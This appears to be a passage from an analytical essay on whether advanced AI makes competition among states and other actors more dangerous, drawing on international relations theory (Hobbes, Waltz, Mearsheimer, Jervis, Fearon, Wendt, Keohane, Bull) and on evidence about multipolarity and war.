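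One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

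A thousand strikes in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams can check targets at the same time, but an army that picks targets faster needs more people to check them, or it accepts more mistakes. If old information caused the Minab strike, a more capable model might have made the same error, unless someone had given it newer information or it had detected that the information was old.

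### Two actors with the same model

Suppose two actors, A and B, have identical AI models, but A can run 100,000 copies at once and B only 100. A has more money to buy or rent hardware, and it controls territory where it can build data centres. B has to either rent hardware from a company that can cut it off or hide a small amount of its own.

A has an overwhelming advantage at any task that requires a lot of work. Suppose each copy can check ten computer programs a day for security flaws, and a country uses a million programs. A would check them all in one day, while B would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years. The same is true of analysing satellite images, running a large government department, or testing thousands of possible designs for a drone.

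The ratio matters less when B needs to succeed only once. If each copy makes one independent attempt to break into something, and each attempt has a probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per attempt, B's 100 copies have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A has 1,000 times as much compute, and its 100,000 copies are almost certain to succeed, but that is less than twice B's chance. If the chance per attempt is only 1 in 100,000, B's chance falls to 0.1% while A's is 63%. Small actors are therefore most dangerous where a single success does great harm and is not very hard to achieve. B could also keep trying for longer. A might do best to use its extra copies to fix the weakness before B finds it. In practice, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra copies help less than the formula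 implies.

Physical work limits what even A can do. Suppose B needs 100 days to develop a new weapon, 50 for its AI to design it and 50 for engineers to build and test it. With 1,000 times as many copies, A might in the best case finish the design in just over an hour. But if building and testing still take 50 days, A is only twice as fast as B overall. To go faster, A needs more workshops, more test sites, or machines that do the physical work.

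### Can AI supply the missing skill?

People who expect AI to make weak actors powerful can reasonably reply to much of this that advanced AI may make skilled people and experienced organisations much less scarce than adoption-capacity theory and the Gillis' work assume. The 300 to 600 people per drone in the Gillis' work were in communications, computers and software, and AI is already good at many tasks in these fields. A model that finds security flaws can also look for the errors that make fighter software hard to get right.

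The UK AI Security Institute's tests of open-weight models on a simulated company network give some support to this view. A group that could never have recruited an expert hacker can now buy some of the same work very cheaply. A new group can also organise itself around AI from the start, without having to persuade leaders attached to older methods.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main reply in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly but took decades to do so. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is often slow because people have to change their habits, firms their procedures and governments their laws. Factories, for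 instance, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electric motors. On this view, even if an AI can do an expert's job, an organisation still has to give it access to the right systems, learn when to trust it and act on its results.

Ukraine's experience supports part of this reply. The country needed new units, new training and a new relationship between soldiers and manufacturers, just as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But it made these changes in about four years while fighting for survival, so competition can make adoption much faster than it was when factories switched to electricity. Armies at peace have moved more slowly. Zagorodnyuk says that exercises in 2025 showed NATO was shockingly unprepared for drone warfare, and that American defence contractors often prevent soldiers from repairing or modifying their own equipment.

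Comparisons between countries have not yet shown a clear effect either. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (July 2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues used five datasets to measure how ready countries are to use AI. They found well-prepared countries in many regions, though a few firms and countries control the advanced chips and large cloud services that the others depend on. They also tested whether greater readiness, or a first national AI strategy, led to later improvements in governance and diplomatic capacity. The effects were small and uncertain. This fits the view that adoption is slow, but the data end in 2023, before the most capable models existed. The outcomes also include online government services and broadband access, which are poor measures of power.

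The "normal technology" view is least convincing for small groups that need to succeed only once. They have few procedures to change and no laws to pass, and they may not mind unreliable AI as long as it eventually works. For armies and economies, a better test would be whether a country can use AI to build something like a modern jet engine without the experienced engineers this has always required. Success would show that AI can supply the missing skill, and it would seriously weaken the argument that complex weapons are too hard to copy.

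## Why do actors with no authority above them compete?

Actors with no authority above them compete because nobody guarantees their safety or enforces promises made to them. For states, this makes some competition very likely, so step 3 of the argument, that such actors compete for power, is largely sound. How hard they compete and whether they fight also depend on how vulnerable they are, how fast power shifts between them and what they believe about one another. The theories behind step 3 fit companies, armed groups and individuals less well, partly because most of these are still subject to a government.

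### Gain, safety and reputation

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes started from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Everyone can therefore hope to get what they want, and when two people want something that only one of them can have, they become enemies.

Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, which leads people to attack for gain; diffidence (distrust), which leads them to attack for safety; and glory, which leads them to attack for reputation. Distrust matters most for this argument because it means a few ambitious people are enough to make everyone else aggressive. Someone who would be content with a small farm can't rely on defending it, because those who enjoy conquest grow stronger with each success. The sensible course is to subdue possible attackers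 before they come.

Hobbes used "war" to mean any period when people are known to be willing to fight and nothing assures them of peace, whether or not they are fighting at the moment. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. He thought that few people in this condition would plant crops or build houses, since others might seize them, and that a common power strong enough to frighten everyone would end it.

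Kings have no authority above them. Hobbes described them as gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, spying on their neighbours and guarding their frontiers with forts. Yet he thought this caused much less misery than war among individuals, because rulers protect the work of their own subjects. He also considered individuals roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, which suggests another difference, since a weak state can't destroy a strong one as easily. If AI allowed small groups to cripple large countries, states would become more like the individuals Hobbes described, with more reason to strike first.

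### Self-help and the pursuit of power

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz attributed competition between states to anarchy rather than human nature. Under anarchy, he argued, each state has to provide for its own security because it can't count on anyone else to do so, a condition he called *self-help*. This limits cooperation even when a deal would benefit both sides, because each worries that the other could gain more and turn the extra gain into weapons, and each avoids depending on others for anything essential. Governments that wanted AI of their own after the United States cut off foreign access in June 2026 reacted much as Waltz would expect, although many were American allies.

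Waltz's theory doesn't depend on leaders being clever or ambitious. He compared states to firms in a market. Firms that fail to copy successful competitors tend to go bankrupt, so the survivors come to resemble one another, whatever their managers intended. The comparison is weak because firms go bankrupt all the time, while conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945.

Waltz thought that states should want only enough power to be safe, because a state that gains too much unites others against it. But John Mearsheimer, another American realist, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that each state should take as much power as it can get at an acceptable cost, since it can't know how much it will need in the future. He assumed that great powers have no authority above them, can all hurt one another, can't be certain of one another's intentions, want most of all to survive,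 and act rationally.

In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) illustrates how quickly intentions can change. In 1945 the United States was allied with China against Japan, and within five years China was its enemy and Japan its friend. He says that to survive, a state must keep its territory, population and resources, and control its own institutions and policies. By this definition, a country whose government ran on AI that a foreign power could switch off might worry about its survival even if nobody threatened to invade it.

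Mearsheimer thinks modern weapons have made great-power war unlikely, but that even a small chance of something so terrible keeps leaders preparing for it. He also accepts that rivals cooperate when their interests coincide, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Even so, he believes states in anarchy have "no choice but to compete", according to India's World's summary of his 2026 article *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*.

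The argument is weak where it moves from uncertainty to seeking as much power as possible. If new weapons alarm a rival into building more of its own, restraint may be safer. Charles Glaser, also a realist, argued in *Realists as Optimists* (1994) that cooperation can be the best form of self-help.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies realist reasoning to AI. It predicts that even states that don't want to dominate others will compete for AI, because they need to protect themselves. AI that does the work of skilled employees would turn money into labour, so a country's power could come to depend on how many advanced chips it has. A state that shared this view would monitor its rivals' data centres as closely as their armies.

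### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race even if they all want to keep things as they are. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states often can't protect themselves without alarming other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open. But that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

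Jervis analysed the problem with two games. In the *stag hunt*, which comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does best by betraying a partner who stays loyal. The table applies both games to two states, A and B, that can arm or hold back. Each pair of numbers ranks the outcome for A, then for B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

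| What the states do | Stag hunt (A, B) | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| A arms, B holds back | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| A holds back, B arms | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Both arm | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. So both arm and each gets a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is true of a single round, but repetition can change it. In the stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and arms only if it fears the other will arm.

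How much trust the stag hunt requires depends on how bad it is to be caught unarmed. If the numbers are amounts and not just ranks, A should hold back when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being caught unarmed were worth −10 instead of 1, A would have to be more than 92% sure. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. He also thought international life is less brutal than Hobbes's state of nature because states are much harder to kill than people and can often safely wait to see what others do.

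Britain and Austria illustrate the difference. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most disturbances on the Continent because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong neighbours and many subjects who might imitate a foreign revolution, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics, and that claim threatened those countries in turn.

Much of the disagreement over an AI race is about this number. People who think that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all others are in effect using −10 or worse, and hardly any promise would reassure them. If a state that fell behind could catch up within a year, the number would be closer to −1, and holding back would be much less dangerous. These numbers also depend on Jervis's military variable, which is whether it is easier to attack or to defend.

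A government may also misjudge whether a rival is aggressive. Jervis quotes American officials who argued in 1949 that no country had reason to fear the new NATO alliance unless it was planning aggression. They didn't consider that the Soviet Union might object out of fear, even if it planned no attack. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s and treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances that could be satisfied.

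### Why don't they make a deal?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that anarchy and the security dilemma don't by themselves explain why wars happen. War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand to divide what they are disputing roughly as a war would. A theory of war must therefore explain why they fail to reach such a deal.

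Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ. The value of fighting is then:

for A: *p* − *c*ᴬ

for B: 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ

Both sides prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ. Fearon calls this range of deals the *bargaining range*. Its width is the total cost of war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. In his example, two players divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning it all, which is worth $30 on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

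The result assumes that the players don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. People can usually share even a prize that looks indivisible, such as a throne, by taking turns, drawing lots or paying the side that goes without. Fearon notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that wars over indivisible prizes happen because the sides can't trust each other to keep a deal.

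One of the two remaining explanations for war between rational states is private information. If both players in the $100 game are sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split satisfies them both. They can't resolve this by telling each other how strong they are, because each gains from exaggerating. Before their war of 1904, Russia badly underestimated Japan. Japan could not prove how good its forces were, because Russia would not have believed mere words, and explaining the war plan in detail could have ruined it.

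AI may make this problem worse. Outsiders can count missiles in satellite photographs, but they can't assess the abilities of a secret model. A government that demonstrated a powerful cyberweapon might also show its rival which weaknesses to repair.

The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which the sides can find a good deal but at least one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it, and neither can deter cheating by threatening to punish it later, because the victim would be dead. Fearon doubts that fear of a first strike often causes war by itself, or that it did even in 1914, but it can narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and make other problems more dangerous.

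Another commitment problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small Finnish islands, and Finland refused partly because it believed Stalin would use them to demand more. Similarly, a government that sells its rival advanced chips in return for a concession may face a stronger rival at the next negotiation.

Fearon's theory identifies what can prevent a deal, but it is not very good at predicting particular wars. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis led to war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders should often have concluded from a rival's firmness that their own chances of winning were lower, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He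 therefore suggested that disagreements about relative power may come more from leaders' limited ability to judge a complicated situation than from private information.

### When power shifts quickly

A rapid shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have full information and neither wants to fight. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds, and the winner of a first-round war takes the whole prize in both. A's probability of winning a war is 0.8 in the first round but only 0.2 in the second. Each side loses 0.1 by going to war. If A fights in the first round, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

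If A waits, B can offer it at most the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second round, B could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it will not accept less, and A can get at most 0.3. Waiting therefore gives A at most 1.3, and nothing B can offer will prevent war.

Both would still prefer some peaceful deals. If A received 0.8 in each round, it would have 1.6 in total, and B would have 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it can expect from war. But B can't bind itself to accept only 0.2 in the second round, when fighting would bring it 0.7. The result changes if A's position declines less:

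| A's chance of winning later | Fighting now gives A | Waiting gives A at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Peace is possible if the later chance is 0.6. Even if B bargained as hard as it could in the second round, A would get 0.5 in that round and 1.5 overall, which is as much as it could expect from war.

Fearon's own model has endless rounds, but the logic is the same. He emphasises that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to stay out of the Balkans once it was strong enough to get its way there. Fearon doesn't think this alone caused the war, but it made Germany more willing to risk one.

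Fast AI progress resembles the fall from 0.8 to 0.2 because power may shift a great deal before governments can agree on a new settlement. A treaty often takes years to negotiate, while the best models of 2026 improved noticeably within months. A slower shift would let the sides adjust their deal gradually. A promise not to exploit an AI lead would also be hard to enforce, since the leader could train or run models in secret.

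Fear of a rival's sudden rise has led people to consider extreme measures before. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They think some leaders might respond to a rival's AI project with sabotage or attacks on data centres.

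However, the United States attacked neither country, and the model provides one possible reason. If war did more than 0.6 worth of damage to each side in the example, A would get less than 1 by fighting now. B could then always prevent war by offering A the whole of the first prize, however far A's later chances fell. Nuclear weapons can do far more damage than that. Sabotage is less destructive than war and harder to trace, so the argument is a better reason to expect secret attacks on AI projects than to expect open war.

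The example also assumes that a lead in AI quickly becomes military power. If the need to build factories, train people and reorganise slows this down, as it has with earlier technologies, the shift will be closer to the fall from 0.8 to 0.6. Even then, a government that wrongly believes its rival is about to become unbeatable has the same reason to attack as if it were right.

Fearon mentions that a rising state could solve this problem by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals gain territory to match their own gains. A state that leads in AI could give its rival chips or model weights, which cost almost nothing to copy. Paid access would not be enough, because the leader could cut it off after growing stronger.

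### How beliefs, institutions and rules can limit competition

Alexander Wendt, the best-known constructivist in international relations, argues in *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992) that self-help and power politics come from the way states have treated one another, not from anarchy. For example, American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbours of the United States. Similarly, British missiles did not frighten Americans as Soviet ones did.

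Wendt imagines two actors meeting for the first time, with no good reason to assume the worst of each other. One makes a gesture, and the other interprets it and responds. If the response seems threatening, they may gradually become enemies, and if it seems friendly, they may learn to trust each other. In a later book, Wendt distinguished three kinds of anarchy, in which states treat one another as enemies, as rivals who respect each other's right to exist, or as friends. E-IR's *An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’* reports a criticism of the thought experiment, that real actors have ideas about strangers before they meet them.

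A realist would reply that friendly beliefs are a poor guarantee when a mistake could be fatal. The reversal of alliances after 1945 can support either theory. Mearsheimer uses it to show that allies can become enemies, but in the same period West Germany and Japan went from enemies of the United States to lasting friends. A better test would be a case in which beliefs changed much more than power did. Wendt's main example was the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose new view of the West helped to end the Cold War before the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet economy was already in trouble, though, so the effects of power and beliefs are hard to separate here too.

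If Wendt is right, the idea of an AI race is partly self-fulfilling. American and Chinese officials who believe the winner will take everything will treat each other's research as a threat, even if that belief is false. Because AI is new, shared ideas about it may be less settled than those about nuclear weapons, so there may still be time to influence them.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) accepts the realist assumptions that states are self-interested and have no ruler, but argues that they can still cooperate through *institutions*, meaning lasting sets of rules and the organisations that support them. To reach agreements and keep them working, governments have to find out what others are doing, negotiate each issue and watch for cheating. An institution does much of this work once for all its members. It also makes a reputation for honesty more valuable, because a government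 that cheats on one agreement finds it harder to get the next. States therefore often maintain an institution after the powerful state that founded it has declined.

One of Keohane's cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries created after the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974. It did little to stop its members from bidding up prices during another shortage in 1979, but it helped them avoid doing the same in 1980. This suggests that institutions can help even when they can't force their members to obey, and that members may need to learn how to use them.

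In Fearon's terms, Keohane's institutions are best at reducing private information. Inspectors who could count the chips in data centres might convince two governments that neither was secretly far ahead. They would help less with a rapid shift in power, where both sides already know the facts but the side that grows stronger will later want a better deal. An institution could help by slowing the shift, for instance by limiting how quickly each side may expand its data centres.

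*Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* (Jervis, 1999) argues that realists and supporters of Keohane's approach disagree about how much conflict is unnecessary for states that want to be secure, not really about how much conflict there is. Someone who thinks most of the AI race is unnecessary has a reason to build institutions now, while someone who thinks it is unavoidable will expect such institutions to fail when they are most needed.

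The Australian scholar Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that shared rules can produce order among states without a ruler. He distinguished a *system* of states, which merely affect one another, from a *society* of states, whose members recognise common interests and feel bound by common rules. He argued that every society tries to limit violence, make sure people keep their promises and keep possessions reasonably secure. States pursue these goals through diplomacy, international law, the balance of power, the special role of the great powers and sometimes war. Bull rejected the argument that states must need a government above them just as individuals do, partly because states are less vulnerable than individuals.

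Bull pointed out that states that break a rule usually still try to justify doing so, which they would have no reason to do if the rules meant nothing. Mearsheimer replies that no law will stop leaders from starting a war they think their country needs to survive. Both can be right, since Bull never claimed that rules prevent all wars, and rules may govern most relations between states but fail in the most dangerous moments. The lack of shared rules may be a more serious problem for AI. Diplomats know what it means to send an army across a border, but governments have not agreed on what a state may do when a rival's training run frightens it.

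### Do the theories fit non-state actors?

The first assumption of realism, according to the textbook chapter *Realism*, is that states are the most important actors. Many of the theory's other assumptions depend on it. Mearsheimer defines survival partly by territory and population, which companies and hacker groups don't have.

AI companies that each cut corners on safety because they expect their competitors to do so may resemble players in a prisoner's dilemma, except that they have an authority above them. A government can impose the same rule on all the companies in its territory, and Anthropic's compliance in June 2026 shows that even a leading developer obeys. Competition between companies in different countries is closer to anarchy, because each government may refuse to restrain its own companies.

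Armed groups that control territory fit this explanation better. They have something to lose, they often have no effective government over them, and their neighbours can find them. Fearon suggests that a group such as the Chechens may fight a losing war against a much larger state to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Militias and gangs are easier to destroy than states, so the security dilemma may be even worse among them. But the Mafia's lotteries show that criminals who can't take their disputes to court may still settle them peacefully.

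A group without a fixed address is much harder to bargain with. It can't easily prove its strength, because doing so might help the police find it. The other side can't check whether it has kept a promise to destroy a weapon or delete a model. Its leaders may also be unable to hold their followers to a deal, since some could leave with a copy of the model and carry on. These are severe forms of Fearon's two problems. But hiding also protects the group, so it may have less need than a state to attack first out of fear.

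The theories fit worst where an actor doesn't want to survive or values violence for its own sake. Fearon assumes that fighting is costly to both sides. If a group enjoys revenge so much that its cost of war is −0.3, while the state's cost is 0.1, the bargaining range has a width of −0.2, so no deal exists that both would prefer to fighting. Such a group is dangerous because of what it wants, which the structure of the international system does little to explain. It doesn't have to be powerful or afraid of anyone, and it isn't competing for power in Waltz's sense.

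The theories of Wendt, Keohane and Bull also fit such groups poorly. Attackers who meet their victims only once have no chance to learn to trust them, and groups that reject the order of states have little use for its institutions. Bull considered whether states might come to share authority with many other organisations, as kings once did with the Church, lords and cities, and whether private groups might again use force across borders. He called such an order a *new medievalism* and warned that if it resembled medieval Europe, it would probably be more violent than the system of states.

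## Are worlds with many powers less stable?

Nobody has shown that wars become more frequent as the number of great powers rises. There is somewhat better evidence that wars are larger when power is spread among several states. The history of great powers therefore gives only modest support to step 4 of the argument, that competition among many actors is unstable or violent. It is also a poor guide to a world in which hundreds of companies, armed groups and individuals have advanced AI, because it involves no more than eight major powers at a time.

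### The case for many powers

The modern debate began with *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964), which defined a stable system as one that will probably keep its essential features, meaning that no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. For an individual country, stability meant that it would probably keep its independence and territory without having to fight for survival.

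Some scholars thought that more powers made a system more stable, partly because of cross-cutting ties. In a world of two blocs, every dispute sets the same countries against each other. With several powers, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on the next, and some countries are on good enough terms with both sides to mediate. In 1968, for example, the United States and North Vietnam both accepted France's offer of Paris as a neutral place to meet. Wayman adds in *Bipolarity and War* (1984) that states can exploit such ties. The Soviet Union won friends among Arab governments that disliked communism by arming them against Israel.

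Deutsch and Singer's other reason was that governments have limited attention. An arms race requires each side to concentrate on the other, and this becomes harder as the number of possible rivals grows. Among *n* actors, the number of pairs is:

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Each actor has *n* − 1 others to watch, so it can give each of them an average of 1/(*n* − 1) of its attention. Suppose two powers that give each other their full attention fight one war a century. The table shows how many wars to expect if that rate holds for every pair regardless of the number of actors, and how many to expect if the rate falls in proportion to attention.

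| Actors | Pairs | Attention per rival | Wars per century, same danger per pair | Wars per century, danger falls with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | About 1% | 4,950 | 50 |

Even in the last column, the total number of wars rises, because there are more actors and each still fights one war a century on average. For the total to fall, the risk of war between two rivals has to fall faster than the attention they give each other.

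Deutsch and Singer got this result by assuming that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two come close to fighting. If the minimum were 20% and states divided their attention evenly, five powers could still fight one another, but seven could not, because each would give any rival only about 17%. In practice, governments divide their attention unevenly. Germany before 1914, for example, worried far more about France and Russia than about Japan.

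In their model, even multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves, though more slowly than a world of two tight blocs. They hoped that the move away from the bipolar world of the early 1950s would allow time to find a better basis for order, if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The case for two powers

Waltz argued the opposite in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and again in *Theory of International Politics*. He agreed that more powers divide a government's attention but thought this made miscalculation more likely. When only one rival can threaten a superpower's survival, the superpower watches that rival closely and reacts quickly to any gain it makes. It can also restrain its allies because its own survival doesn't depend on them. In 1956 the United States made Britain and France, two of its closest allies, abandon their seizure of the Suez Canal.

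With more powers, governments also find it harder to predict who will side with whom. Waltz wrote in 2000 that uncertainty about the relative strength of states grows in multipolar systems. If two of five powers go to war, each of the other three can join either side or stay out, which makes 27 possible line-ups. With eight powers, there are 729. A government that plans for the wrong line-up may start a war it can't win, or fail to prepare for one it could have deterred.

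Waltz's main example of bipolarity is the Cold War, when both superpowers could also retaliate with nuclear weapons. He counted those weapons among the reasons for peace, so the case can't show how much of the peace came from having only two powers. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, point out that his theory also leads to conflicting predictions. Superpowers that don't need small allies should stay out of distant disputes, but Waltz also expected them to overreact to such disputes because no one else could stop the rival. Christensen and Snyder think bipolarity favours limited involvement, and they blame domestic politics and mistaken ideas when superpowers do more.

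The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* that bipolarity may be particularly dangerous when one of the two powers is falling behind. This matters for AI because a close rival that watches every advance may also notice that its last good chance to act is passing.

### The case for one power

Wars between great powers are impossible if only one great power exists. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance was peaceful and likely to last. No state was strong enough to challenge the United States, so the others had less reason to compete for leadership or to fear that a small change in the balance of power would lead to a major war. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

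Monteiro (2011) replied in *Unrest Assured* that a world with one great power can still have many wars. Weak states that refuse to accommodate the dominant power have no other great power to protect them, so they try to improve their own position, and this brings them into conflict with the dominant power. If that power withdraws from a region instead, it no longer restrains the states there from fighting one another.

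Monteiro pointed out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Those 22 years made up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the country's time at war. This is good evidence that unipolarity is not peaceful for the dominant power, but counting years gives a small intervention the same weight as a world war. In *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, Terhalle (2011) objected that Monteiro neglected domestic politics in explaining which states the United States attacks, and argued that unipolarity is more peaceful than theorists predict.

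Some of the dispute is about what "stability" means. A footnote in *Unrest Assured* explains that Waltz at first used the word to cover both peace and how long a system lasts, and later corrected this. Wohlforth went back to requiring both, while Monteiro avoided the word. Under Deutsch and Singer's definition, a system in which one nation becomes dominant is no longer stable, even if there is no war. In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro accepted that American dominance could last but still expected it to produce frequent conflict.

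### How alliances failed in 1914 and the 1930s

Christensen and Snyder describe two opposite ways alliances among several powers can fail. In *chain-ganging*, a state follows a reckless ally into war because that ally's defeat would endanger its own security. In *buck-passing*, a state leaves others to resist an aggressor, hoping to avoid the burden or to grow stronger while they exhaust one another.

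The usual example of chain-ganging is 1914. After the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary made harsh demands on Serbia, confident that Germany would support it. Waltz argues that Germany had to follow because the collapse of its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Russia mobilised in response to Austria-Hungary's preparations against Serbia. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia, so a dispute in the Balkans became a war across the continent.

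*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) denies that the First World War began this way and calls the theory's logic flawed. The Balkan crisis of November 1912 gives some reason to agree. When Austria mobilised part of its army, French leaders seemed keener on a military response than the Russians were. Raymond Poincaré, soon to be president, told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. But France encouraged its ally partly because it feared having to face Germany alone, after Russia had given it little support against Germany in a crisis over Morocco the year before. Dependence on an ally can therefore make a state more aggressive even when the ally doesn't drag it into war.

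In the 1930s the same European powers did too little to stop Germany. When Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to lead the opposition to Hitler. Some British and French leaders hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other back or fight to exhaustion. In 1939 Stalin said that his country would not pull other people's chestnuts out of the fire. Hitler was able to take on his opponents one at a time.

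A theory that predicts both too much and too little support for allies needs another factor to explain which will happen. Christensen and Snyder argue that it depends on what leaders believe about attack and defence. Before 1914, leaders expected quick, decisive offensives, so they thought an ally might fall before help arrived. After years of trench warfare, leaders in the 1930s expected attacks to be slow and costly, so they thought it safe to wait. Both beliefs were almost exactly wrong, because defence had the advantage in 1914 and conditions were much better for the attacker by the late 1930s.

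The explanation fits both cases, but Christensen and Snyder built it to fit them. Another possible explanation is that leaders in the 1930s avoided firm alliances because they blamed such alliances for the previous war. Christensen and Snyder found little evidence for this but had not looked hard for it. If their explanation is right, governments' beliefs about AI weapons could matter as much as the weapons' actual capabilities. Exaggerated claims that AI makes a surprise attack unbeatable would then encourage allies to commit early and unconditionally.

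### What the statistics show

Wayman's study used data on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, a group that varied between four and eight states, to try to settle the dispute. It separated two things that earlier writers had often combined under "bipolarity": how concentrated power is, and whether states have sorted themselves into two hostile camps. In the Second World War, power was spread among several strong states, but they formed two camps. In the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union still had most of the power in Europe, but the camps had loosened. In the 1815 to 1965 data, the two measures had almost no correlation.

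Wayman classed power as bipolar when the two strongest states had more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. Power was multipolar for 34% of the time, and 27% of the wars began in those years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But about three-quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, while about three-quarters of those that began under bipolarity were small. Wayman measured size in nation-months, so three countries at war for ten months count as 30.

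This supports Waltz less than it seems to. The cutoff classifies about two-thirds of the 150 years as bipolar, but only 20 of them came after 1945, so most of the "bipolar" years fall in a period that historians usually call multipolar. The result is better evidence about concentrated power than about a world of two superpowers.

The results for alliances support Deutsch and Singer, but only in the 20th century. When the major powers became less divided into blocs in that century, less war tended to follow (a correlation of −0.56). In the 19th century, more war tended to follow looser alliances. Wayman suggests that hostile states in that period may have left their blocs to keep their options open, so the same hostility may have caused both the loosening and the wars. If the 20th-century results hold, Waltz could be right about power and Deutsch and Singer about alliances.

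Other researchers have reached different results:

- Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose work Wayman discusses, counted pairs of blocs among all states in the 20th century. More pairs went with more war in the next five years (a correlation of 0.32).
- Michael Haas concluded in *International Subsystems* (1970) that bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars. Wayman found the opposite on both points and suspected that Haas had classified historical systems too impressionistically.
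- Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and rarer when it was either very even or very uneven. The effect of the number of major powers also depended on how unequal they were.

The formula for counting pairs is correct, but it assumes that every actor matters equally, which can mislead. For 1960, Bueno de Mesquita's method treated Finland and Mongolia as a bloc of their own. Adding that bloc to the other ten raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have.

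Lee Ray and Bentley (2010) concluded in *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* that almost four decades of research on concentrated power and war had produced inconsistent results, and that many of the theories behind them were implausible or illogical. They didn't think a better index of power would solve the problem.

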